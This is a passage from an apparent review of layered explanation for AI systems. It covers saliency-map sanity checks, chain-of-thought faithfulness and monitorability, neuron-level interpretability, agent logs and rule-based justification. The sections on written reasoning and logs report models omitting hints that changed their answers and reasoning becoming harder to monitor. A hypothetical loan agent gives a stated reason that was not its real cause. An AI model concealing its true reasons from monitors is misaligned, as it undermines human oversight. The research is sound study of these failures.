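A map that describes a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on several networks, including Inception v3, a widely used classifier of everyday photos. They replaced its learned weights with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back to the input. After each stage, they recomputed the maps and measured their similarity to the originals.

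Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when all the network's weights were randomized. Maps from GradCAM and the plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, did change, so those two methods passed the test.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the image had mixed results. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. The image remains visible in such a map even if the gradient is noise. This affects LRP, because in networks with a common type of neuron and no biases, one version of the ε-rule is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the image. Adebayo and colleagues did not test deep Taylor decomposition.

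In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network has learned nothing useful about what a handwritten zero looks like. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the zero as positive evidence, much as a viewer would expect from a sound classifier. They compare this to medical scans, where an explanation that stays the same after diagnoses are assigned at random does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

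These results show a gap in the definition of the traceability layer. Guided backpropagation counts as transparency-based because it uses the network's weights and activations, yet its maps barely depend on what the network learned. It also had the highest precision in the video experiment. Hiley and colleagues had a separate reason to distrust that score, because the areas guided backpropagation marked overlapped with those of deep Taylor by only 2.8% and with those of GradCAM by less than 1%. Developers filling this layer should therefore record both where the map came from and how the method performed on a test of this kind.

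*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the 2018 test depends on the choice of images. If a photo has one prominent object, a map has little else to mark, whether or not the network has learned anything. The researchers instead combined two objects in one image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, because it marked the right object for each network and its maps looked different from those for a random network. A method that fails the 2018 test can therefore still be useful for some purposes.

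Passing the randomisation test is only a minimum requirement. Researchers still use it for new methods, and *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that maps from a new technique changed substantially as the network was randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps before and after randomisation for a new image classifier, and concludes that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees." That conclusion is too strong, because the result shows only that the maps depend on the network's weights, and such maps can still mark the wrong regions.

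### Scoring the maps

A more direct check is to mask or alter the marked pixels, as suggested for the gorilla object. Researchers have turned this idea into metrics for ranking saliency methods. Tomsett and colleagues examined three:

- **Most relevant first.** Alter pixels one after another, starting with the most relevant, and average the fall in the score. A good map should produce a large fall.
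- **Least relevant first.** Do the same in the opposite order. A good map should produce a small fall.
- **Faithfulness.** Alter single pixels separately and measure how closely each change in the score matches the relevance of that pixel.

Researchers scored four saliency methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network and just outlines the objects in the photo. They used all 10,000 test images and one network, which classified small photos into ten categories with 86% accuracy.

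The rankings depended on details that should not matter. On the most-relevant-first metric, gradient times input ranked first when the researchers replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP did when they used random colours. On the least-relevant-first metric, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. An edge detector ignores the network, so a metric that ranks it this highly is not measuring how well a map reflects the network.

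Tomsett and colleagues then checked whether each metric ranked the methods in the same order from image to image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when the rankings are the same for every image and 0 when they are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The metrics' values ranged from 0.04 to 0.48. The highest fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector, which that metric had ranked more consistently than the real methods.

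The metrics were also inconsistent with each other. Correlations between faithfulness and the most-relevant-first metric ranged from 0 to 0.34. For SHAP, the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first scores had a correlation of 0.77. Because a good map should score high on one of these two metrics and low on the other, this positive correlation means that images whose maps did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

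Part of the problem is that altered images may look unlike anything in the training data, so a score can fall because the image has become strange rather than because it has lost an important feature. Replacing pixels with an average colour can also leave an edge visible at lower contrast. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested a single model and that their results show only that such metrics *can* be unreliable. They advise developers to use several metrics and check their reliability on their own model and data. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) follows part of this advice by applying two of Tomsett and colleagues' reliability tests to new metrics.

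This matters particularly for the explanation object, because a ranger needs to know whether the map for photo 0417 is right, and a good average over thousands of images doesn't establish that. The masking check for linking the model to the map is still worth doing, but a developer should repeat it with different replacement colours and be cautious if the results conflict.

### Using interpretable models instead

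Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on models people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a table of points, rather than on explanations of black-box models. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly, she reasoned, would make the black box unnecessary, while any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and a judge or doctor can't tell which. She also objected that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network relies on but not how it uses them, and that the maps for a correct and an incorrect label can look alike.

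Rudin also argued that when data has meaningful variables, there is often little or no difference in accuracy between readable models and less readable ones. In one of her examples, a few rules about age and criminal history predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use.

Her case is strong for the loan model, whose inputs are facts such as income and debt. If the bank used a table of points, the traceability layer could show the table with the applicant's values filled in. The table would be the model itself, so no one would need to test whether the explanation reflected the model.

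Photo 0417 is harder because a single pixel means nothing, and no one can easily write down in advance which combinations of pixels make up a brow ridge. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) reply to the objection on these grounds. Neural networks learn useful features from raw data, so they do well on images, sound, video and language, where people struggle to define them by hand. Military operations, medicine and autonomous driving all depend on such data.

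The reply explains why people need networks, but it doesn't make the explanations more reliable. Tomsett and colleagues accept that many post-hoc explanations are hard to validate and that some fail basic sanity checks. They look to networks that are easier to interpret by design, which would answer part of Rudin's objection. Rudin has worked on such networks herself, including image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned examples. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* describes another design, which makes it easier to see what each patch of an image contributes. The design's developers still ran the randomisation test on its maps.

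## Traceability in language models and AI agents

A large language model reads text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An AI agent is usually a language model with tools that let it open files, run other programs and change records, often over many steps. Developers offer three things as a trace of what such a system did: the reasoning the model writes out, the activity of its internal parts, and logs of what the agent read, called and changed.

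Of the three traces, only the internal activity can serve as the traceability layer as Preece and colleagues define it, and none of the research below applies their scheme. All three can still help someone who asks why an agent did something, as long as nobody confuses them.

### Written reasoning

Many models generate written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the model's input as it continues, so it can affect the answer. But although the network's calculations produce the text, the text does not record them. It can omit steps that led to the answer and include steps that made no difference.

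A model's chain of thought is still informative. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read it did far better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and outputs, and longer chains improved their performance.

Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model the same question with and without a hint at one of the answers. They pick out the cases where the hint changed the model's choice and check whether the model mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that Anthropic used this test in 2025 and found faithfulness rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. It then compares the thinking text of open-weight models with the answers users see. In 55.4% of cases, the thinking text mentioned the hint but the answer did not. However, the comparison relied on keywords, and a model that mentions a hint has not necessarily admitted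 to following it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports large differences between model families, and finds that models were less open about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests of this kind depend on tricking the model, and so detect less as models improve. They measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour in similar cases. They gave 18 models short case descriptions, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked each for a judgement and an explanation. They then chose a second case from the same dataset that differed in at most two details. Five other language models predicted the judgement on the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers did this for 7,000 pairs of cases about health,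 business and ethics, and scored the explanations by normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, they have gained 4 of a possible 20 points, so the NSG is 20%. Every model's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model explains its answers using information about itself that other models lack.

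However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

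Unlike that example, most failures did not look like concealed bias. In an income prediction task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two cases differed in education, while differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues infer that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant factors.

A high gain shows that an explanation helps predict a model's decisions, but not that it describes their cause. If a model's loan decisions depended on applicants' postcodes but its explanations cited income, the explanations would still predict the decisions well wherever postcode and income are correlated.

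With an agent, there is also a step from the decision to the action. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examined both steps in a poker simulator. When the models had to state their decision on a labelled line, they almost always carried it out. The mismatch rate between decision and action was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 1.4% and 1.8% for two other models. A cruder method, which searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", gave mismatch rates of 22% to 26% for the two models where it worked. Much of that was measurement error, because the text often mentions several options before the final decision.

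The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity (roughly, its chance of winning) at 0.42 and the pot odds (the equity it needed to justify staying in) at 0.167. It restated the rule to raise if equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05. That called for a raise, but Haiku only matched the bet, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Misapplied rules accounted for a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, and 99.5% of these mistakes were too cautious. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut their rate from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Misapplied rules made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors, so the problem varies by model.

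An auditor who confirms that an agent did what it said it would do has checked a step that rarely fails. Even if the decision follows from the stated reasoning, that doesn't prove the reasoning produced it, because a model can write a sound argument for a choice it would have made anyway.

Any such check also needs to be repeated. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can respond differently each time it runs, so a single run is not definitive evidence of faithfulness. Asking for an explanation can also change the model's performance on the task.

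The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming less informative as models advance. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining to a greater ability to reason without writing anything down. Developers may be able to counteract this with an extra stage of training, described in Bakker and Anwar's *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), that rewards chains of thought for carrying information about the model's output. Monitoring improved for all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. But text can be informative about an output without giving its cause, so this training would not by itself make the reasoning a faithful trace.

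### Neurons and circuits

A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that corresponds to a concept, and a circuit is a group of connected parts that produce a behaviour. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer updates a list of numbers for each token by adding its output to it. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by how active the neuron is. The final list determines the score of each possible next token.

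Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". To find the circuit that produced this output, a developer takes the difference between the scores for the two words and works backwards to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it, much as layer-wise relevance propagation divides a classifier's score among pixels. Arora and colleagues make these estimates with gradients. The neurons with the largest contributions, and the connections between them, are the candidate circuit.

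The developer then switches those neurons off. If the preference for "are" disappears, but switching off an equal number of other neurons leaves it intact, the developer has good evidence that the circuit helped cause the choice.

This does not establish what the neurons mean. Developers usually describe a neuron from the texts that activate it, but some neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. A well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack several concepts into each neuron and turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. This method fits the traceability layer better than LIME does because it starts from internal activity. But the second network only approximates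 that activity, and its errors can end up in the explanation.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that this detour is largely unnecessary. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He calls the audits preliminary and notes that the figure depends on how much weak activity one includes and what counts as one job. Some neurons appeared to have a second job only because the tools used to study them were poor. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also became active in seemingly unrelated texts, often because the next word was "boat". A tool that looked only at the preceding words could not detect this.

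Work at Anthropic supports part of this argument. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it, and tests these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron was active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it was adding "John". An automated description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention the name.

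If these results hold up, a traceability layer for a language model could refer directly to the model's own neurons, rather than through a second network, and describe each one by what it adds to the output. It would still have to cover many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing a large number of them, although most of the neurons involved represent related concepts.

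The length of such a trace is a bigger obstacle than its vocabulary. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, but this still left 320 active neurons in each layer for every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error across 23 open models and found that bigger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An agent may produce thousands of tokens in one task, so a developer would have to trace a few decisive ones, such as the token that commits the agent to refusing a loan, and leave out most of what led up to them.

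A readable account can also be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It cites similar reports in AI, where several kinds of method, including sparse autoencoders and causal analyses, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends that researchers test each finding against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is. This approach extends the randomisation test for saliency maps to language models.

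Neuron-level tracing is also limited in practice because it requires access to the model's weights. A bank that uses a provider's model over the internet normally receives only text.

### Logs and other records

*From Features to Actions* (2026) argues that an explanation of an agent must cover its sequence of actions and tool calls as well as its final text. Logs provide that sequence and so give record traceability, the ability to reconstruct a decision from stored records. The software around the model usually writes the log, so the model can misreport which file it opened without changing the entry, as long as the agent cannot edit the log.

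A log of actions is much less useful without a record of which system took them. An agent's behaviour depends on its model version, instructions, tools and settings, and any of these can change while the program's own code stays the same. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, calls this combination the behavioural tuple and examines whether development platforms record it when a team moves an AI system from testing into use. Azarang distinguishes three levels of record:

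- *provenance*: where a thing came from;
- *traceability*: how things relate to one another, such as a test result and a release;
- *justifiability*: whether the evidence available at the time was good enough to approve the move.

Only a check for justifiability can block a release. In one system Azarang describes, a release went ahead even though the field for identifying what the team had tested was empty in all fourteen evidence records.

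Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms and found none that records a digest of the behavioural tuple by default. A digest is a short code computed from the content, so it changes whenever the content does. Of the 27 platforms for serving models and running agents, 16 record version numbers by default, but someone can change what a version number points to.

In a second study, Azarang looked at 30 public software projects, including 15 chosen because they use tools for certifying releases. Seven of these 15 published only source code, so an outsider could not check whether a test was linked to a finished product as their settings specified. Of the seven others that Azarang could check, five had the full link. The classifications involve some judgement, since two rounds of grading agreed on only 23 of the 30 projects for one measure and 19 for the other.

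These levels resemble the three layers mainly in name, because they concern the release of a system rather than a particular decision. Azarang's justifiability is closer to the layered scheme's assurance than to its justification. The finding still matters for individual decisions, since an investigator who wants to rerun one needs to know exactly which system made it.

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability for language models and presents a framework with four layers: provenance, application logic, human oversight, and governance and redress. Traceability runs through all four, as do clear roles and continuous monitoring. Because the layers cover both the deployed system and the organisation around it, a LAAF record would help to establish who must answer for a harmful decision and how the affected person can get it corrected, which the explanation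 object does not cover.

The review also helps explain why complete records are hard to assemble. One company supplies the model, another may add the instructions and tools, and a third sets the policy and deploys the system. Each may hold part of the trace, and the model's supplier may update it after release. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe LAAF as a synthesis of the literature, not a validated product. They found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects.

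*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) proposes the design closest to a layered explanation of an agent. The paper considers drug manufacturing, where staff must follow a fixed procedure when something goes wrong, such as contamination of a raw material. In the proposed design, a formal model of the procedure determines which step comes next, and a language model carries it out, for example by rating the problem as minor, major or critical. Another component checks the answer against fixed rules before the process can continue.

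For an auditor examining such a rating, the procedure model can show why the step took place at that point. The language model's reasoning and cited evidence bear on how it reached the rating, and the checking component's record shows whether the rating met the formal rules. Rombach and colleagues note that the procedure's trace is faithful by construction, whereas the language model's rationale may not be. They therefore call for "layered explanation architectures" that mark which parts are structurally guaranteed and which are best-effort. The explanation object has no such marks, and adding them would be useful. However, Rombach and colleagues have set out a research agenda and have not yet shown that the design works in practice.

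### A refusal with a complete log

A hypothetical case shows the limits of a log. A bank's agent handles a loan application from someone who earns £2,000 a month, pays £860 a month on existing debts, and was out of work for nine months three years ago. The bank's policy is to refuse anyone whose repayments exceed 40% of income and to ignore gaps in employment that ended more than a year ago. The agent refuses the application and writes, "Your repayments take 43% of your income, and our limit is 40%."

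The reason is true and fits the policy. An analyst still reruns the case 20 times for each of three versions of the file, using the same model, instructions and tool results. The agent refuses the original application every time. With the repayments reduced to £400, it still refuses 18 times and gives other reasons. With the repayments back at £860 and the employment gap removed, it refuses only 3 times. The gap had much more influence than the debts, so the stated reason was unfaithful.

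The table follows Rombach and colleagues in marking each answer.

| Question | What the log shows | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Which system made the decision? | Digests of the model, instructions and tools | Guaranteed |
| What information did the agent receive? | The application, bank statements and policy, including the entry about the gap | Guaranteed |
| Did it check affordability before refusing? | A call to the calculator with the correct figures, and a result of 43% | Guaranteed |
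| What did it change? | The application's status, followed by a letter to the applicant | Guaranteed |
| Did the repayments cause the refusal? | Only that the agent had the figure and cited it; the reruns suggest that they mattered little | Best-effort |
| Did the employment gap cause it? | Only that the gap was in the file; the reruns suggest that it did | Best-effort |
| Does the agent treat other applicants this way? | Nothing; this requires tests on many applications | Not established |

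"Guaranteed" here assumes that the logging software worked properly and that nobody altered the records. In the second row, the log entry proves that the agent received the information about the gap, but not that it used it.

The reruns depend on the log too. The analyst needs the digests to be sure of testing the system that refused this applicant, and the stored tool results so that a change at the credit agency cannot alter the outcome. Even with both, the reruns show only how the agent's behaviour changes with its input. To complete the traceability layer, a developer with access to the weights would have to find the neurons that respond to the employment gap and show that switching them off makes the refusals less frequent.

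The refusal was correct under the bank's policy, so someone who checked only the outcome would find nothing wrong. But an applicant who believed the letter, paid off some debt and applied again would probably be refused again.

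## Justification: showing that the decision was right

The bank's letter gave the refused applicant a good reason for the decision, but it was not the agent's reason. An explanation can also report the model's actual reason when that reason is a bad one. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model meant to help hospitals prioritise pneumonia patients. It predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In the records the model learned from, those patients had done well because they had received better care. An explanation that cited asthma would have been faithful to the model, but no doctor should have accepted the reason.

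Judging a justification means asking whether the stated reason is a good one and whether the model used it. For photo 0417, the saliency map shows which areas influenced the label, which mainly helps answer the second question. The annotation "heavy brow ridge" names what was in those areas, so someone who knows gorillas can judge whether it is a good reason for the label.

Developers can build justifications from labelled features, similar training examples, generated text or explicit rules. The research below describes techniques that developers could use in the justification layer, but it does not apply the three-layer scheme.

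### Naming the features that should matter

An expert can label the brow ridge in a photo correctly even if the classifier ignores it. Ross and colleagues tried to bring the two together by changing how the network learns. An expert marks the parts of each training input that should not matter, and training penalises the network for being sensitive to them. Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which here has three terms:

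L = −Σₙₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term penalises wrong answers. The network gives label *k* a probability of ŷₙₖ for input *n*, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The second term penalises wrong reasons. xₙⱼ is one value in the input, such as a pixel, and Aₙⱼ is 1 if the expert marked it as irrelevant and 0 if not. The derivative measures how much the logarithms of the network's probabilities would change if that value changed slightly. The third term keeps the network's weights, θᵢ, small. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms.

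Suppose the expert marks the feeding platform in photo 0417, and the derivative at one of its pixels is 0.05. With λ₁ at 1,000, the value in most of the experiments, that pixel adds 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 to the loss. A pixel on the brow with the same derivative adds nothing. The network can reduce its loss by becoming less sensitive to the platform.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, so a network could use the square instead of the writing. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same type of network achieved on digits without squares. If the shades in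 the test images had followed the same pattern as in training, the ordinary network would have appeared to work very well.

The method can work with few marked images. In an experiment with small coloured images, marking 50 of them, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to make the network switch from one rule to another, as long as every training batch included marked images. Otherwise, it took about 1,000 marked images.

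The expert still has to identify and mark what is irrelevant, which takes a lot of work if the platform is in a different place in every photo. The penalty removes only the bad reasons someone has thought of, so a network that can no longer use the platform might use the fence behind it instead. The derivative can also be close to zero for a part of the image that matters, if the network is very confident. Because training directly reduces this derivative, a developer should check the result another way, such as by masking the platform.

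Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of networks when nobody can say in advance what is irrelevant. Each network is penalised for relying on whatever the earlier ones relied on, and an expert then chooses the one with the most sensible reasons. For the digits with grey squares, the second network matched the accuracy on normal digits without an expert marking anything.

### Showing similar cases

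An explanation by example presents earlier cases that resemble the current one so that the reader can see what they have in common. One way to find them is to run every training photo through the network, store the activations of a late layer, and select the photos whose activations are closest to those of photo 0417. The network represents these photos similarly, whereas a person choosing by eye might pick photos that it represents differently. Another way is to estimate which training photos influenced the output most, meaning those whose removal from the training data would change the score most. The direct test is to retrain the network without them, but this takes a lot of computation.

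To explain the refused loan, the bank could show the clerk two earlier applicants. One spent 39% of their income on repayments and got the loan, while the other spent 44% and did not. The new applicant, at 43%, appears to fall just beyond the bank's limit of 40%. But if the second applicant had also been out of work, the employment gap could explain both refusals equally well. The clerk would then need examples that differed in only one of these respects, or a counterfactual that changed only one.

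Similar cases also cannot show that the earlier decisions were right, so they would not reveal prejudice in the bank's old lending records. In lending, they raise a privacy problem too, because they come from other customers' files.

### Written reasons and quotations

Generated text can state a reason, so the reader does not have to infer it from examples. But like an agent's written reasoning, it may not give the real cause of the decision. One safeguard is to make the model quote its evidence, since software can check whether a quotation is genuine.

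*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tested this safeguard on automated job interviews. A language model assessed written answers against three criteria for each skill. For each criterion, it judged whether the answer contained positive evidence, negative evidence or too little evidence to tell, and quoted a supporting passage. Software then checked whether the passage appeared in the answer. The system advanced candidates with verified positive evidence on all three criteria, ruled out those with verified negative evidence on any criterion, and deferred every other case.

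In the final test, on 216 answers, the check flagged only 6 of 648 assessments. Disagreements with a set of reference judgements went from 9 of 200 firm recommendations without the check to 8 of 195 with it. In an earlier round, there were 26 disagreements both with and without the check. Even the small improvement in the final test may have another cause, because the two versions also used different rules to turn evidence into a recommendation.

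Nearly all the quotations were genuine, but a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant or too weak to support the conclusion. For example, a candidate may have written "I checked the logs first", but this does not show that the candidate can find a fault. Seven of the nine disagreements concerned answers designed to contain too little evidence either way. Alsayed calls the quotation check traceability. It is a kind of record traceability because it ties an assessment to a stored text, but it does not establish that the passage was a good reason for the assessment or that the model relied on it.

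Alsayed also tried deferring a case unless the model made the same firm recommendation for three differently worded versions of an answer. This withheld 11 more recommendations in the final test, 10 of which had agreed with the reference. A language model wrote the answers, models of the same family produced most of the reference judgements, and no independent expert reviewed them, so a disagreement with the reference is not necessarily an error. Even with better references, the check would still only match strings of text.

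### Rules that compute the decision

If a rule computes the decision, the rule is certain to be part of the system's reason, and people can read it and judge whether it is a good one. Suppose an analyst who monitors microphones in a city defines an explosion as an explosion sound that lasts at least two seconds. Such rules are nearly impossible to write for raw audio, so a neural network first labels each second of sound. If the network gives a probability of 0.9 that the first second contains an explosion sound and 0.8 that the next one does, and the two are independent, the probability of an explosion under the rule is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If they are not independent, it could be between 0.7 and 0.8. The analyst can read directly from the calculation that the justification is an explosion sound in two consecutive seconds, with these probabilities.

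*DeepProbCEP* (Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that works this way. Preece and Cerutti helped develop it, although the research is about detecting events, not layered explanations. In the audio version, existing software converts each second of sound into 128 numbers, from which a small neural network calculates probabilities for ten types of sound, such as sirens, gunshots and barking dogs. The user writes rules in ProbLog, a logic programming language that handles probabilities. The system then converts the rules into additions and multiplications that produce the probability of each event.

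The same arithmetic makes it possible to train the network. Engineers label only the events, because labelling every second of a large audio collection is impractical, as Roig Vilamala, Taylor and colleagues (2020) note in *A Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Complex Event Processing*. If the system gives a real explosion a probability of only 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), the error passes back through the multiplication to the network. Raising the first probability by 0.01 would add 0.008 to the result, while raising the second by the same amount would add 0.009, so training adjusts the second slightly more. Over many examples, the network learns to recognise individual sounds without labels for them.

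In the main tests, an event occurred whenever the latest sound had already occurred within a window of a few seconds. With a two-second window, this rule has the same form as the explosion rule. The table shows accuracy on these tests after training on 1,000 sounds, and on the same test with streams of handwritten digits, which are easier to classify, after training on 5,000 examples. The last column gives the estimated accuracy of a system that never reported an event, assuming ten equally common classes in random order.

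| Window | Digit events | Sound events | Individual sounds | Never reporting an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.3% | 86.6% | 67.0% | about 90% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 76.5% | 65.0% | about 81% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 70.7% | 65.0% | about 73% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 64.0% | 64.1% | about 66% |

The digit results are strong, but the sound results are less impressive than they look. Roig Vilamala and colleagues note that most moments in their test data contain no event, so a system can score well on sounds by reporting no events. The accuracy for individual sounds is more informative. It far exceeds the 10% expected from guessing, but about a third of the labels were wrong. A justification that cites two sirens may therefore be based on applying the rule correctly to sounds that were not sirens.

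The rules greatly reduced how much data the system needed. On digits, it could do better with 100 training examples than two purely neural systems did with 400,000. In the 2020 experiments on sound, an earlier version identified 42% to 52% of the patterns that start or end an event, compared with 18% to 23% for a purely neural system trained on the same data. That comparison used a simple neural network, and the researchers had yet to try types better suited to sequences.

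The system also tolerated many mistakes in its training labels. For digits, random errors did little harm until they affected almost all the labels. For sounds, *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy hardly fell when 20% of the labels were random, but that results became unreliable from 40%. Deliberate errors are a greater threat to the justification. When the researchers relabelled one kind of digit event as another, overall accuracy barely changed, but the system misidentified that event more often as they altered more labels.

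Users of DeepProbCEP can change its rules without retraining the network. After training on one set of digit rules, the researchers substituted quite different ones, with a longer window and exceptions, and accuracy was still 96.3%. DeepProbCEP learns roughly 15 to 25 times more slowly than Neuroplex, a rival system that trains a neural network to imitate the rules. But that network may depart from the rules in untested situations, so the written rules would no longer be a reliable account of the decision. Another weakness of DeepProbCEP is that wrong rules could make it perform worse than a system with none.

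Rules cannot explain why the network labelled a particular second as a siren. That requires a traceability method, such as a relevance map of the sound. The surveillance platform built by Barrett-Powell and colleagues shows relevance maps for single events and symbolic reasoning for combinations of events.

A refused applicant also needs to know why the bank did not approve the loan. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng et al., 2025) describes s(CASP), a logic programming system that explains a conclusion by listing the steps of its proof. If it cannot prove a statement, it gives the proof of the opposite. For example, given the rules that birds fly unless they are abnormal and that penguins are abnormal birds, it can explain why it does not conclude that a penguin flies. Given a lender's rules, it could cite the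 condition that the applicant failed to meet. However, a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from the rules. It does not explain why the rules are sound, which was also the problem with MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

### A proposal for decisions based on documents

A claim for unemployment benefit arrives as forms, letters and bank statements, which a program must interpret before applying any rules. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), Leonelli proposes the Glassbox Framework, in which a language model reads the documents but a Bayesian network determines the outcome. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with probabilities that specify how each variable depends on those pointing to it. Domain experts or legal authorities would define the network before the system handled any claims.

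In Leonelli's hypothetical case, the network contains four conditions: employment, income, residency and past contributions. The language model reports that the claimant is unemployed but finds unclear signs of a regular income. These findings conflict, so the network has the model re-examine the evidence on income. This time the model finds no such signs. The final record gives probabilities of 0.91 for unemployment, 0.83 for no income, 0.97 for residency, 0.88 for sufficient contributions and 0.87 for eligibility. A claimant who disagreed could challenge a specific entry, such as the contribution record.

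The record also lets an auditor raise more precise objections than a paragraph of generated reasons usually would. If the law required all four conditions, the probability of eligibility could not exceed that of the least certain condition, which is 0.83. Either the network allows for exceptions or the eligibility figure of 0.87 is wrong.

Leonelli wants the network to treat the language model's findings as evidence, not as facts. Suppose the network puts the probability that an unemployed claimant has no regular income at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The model then finds a passage that is three times as likely to appear if the claimant does have a regular income. The odds fall to 3 to 1, and the probability to 75%. If the network had treated the finding as a fact, the probability would have fallen to zero.

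Nobody has built the system, so there is no evidence yet that its decisions would be more accurate, more consistent or easier to contest. Leonelli acknowledges that there is no established way to match everyday language to the network's variables, to convert a language model's output into evidence of the right strength, or to decide when to stop sending the model back to the documents.

Leonelli argues that the record would be faithful because the network performs the reasoning. That holds for the calculation, but the language model still interprets the documents and could misread a genuine passage, just as the interview model could. The network would expose a misreading only if it conflicted with something else in the file. The experts could also make mistakes when defining the network, and the same mistakes would then affect every claimant. Leonelli warns that the orderly records might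 give these wrong decisions more authority than a language model's unsupported answer would have.

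## Assurance: showing that the system can be relied on

The assurance layer addresses how often the system goes wrong, which the record of one benefits claim cannot show. Preece and colleagues tied this layer to a policy or an ontology and illustrated it with counterfactual images. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, in a later paper on trust calibration, also wanted systems to estimate their own uncertainty. None of the research below uses the three-layer scheme, but all of it could supply material for this layer.

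### How many clean tests are enough

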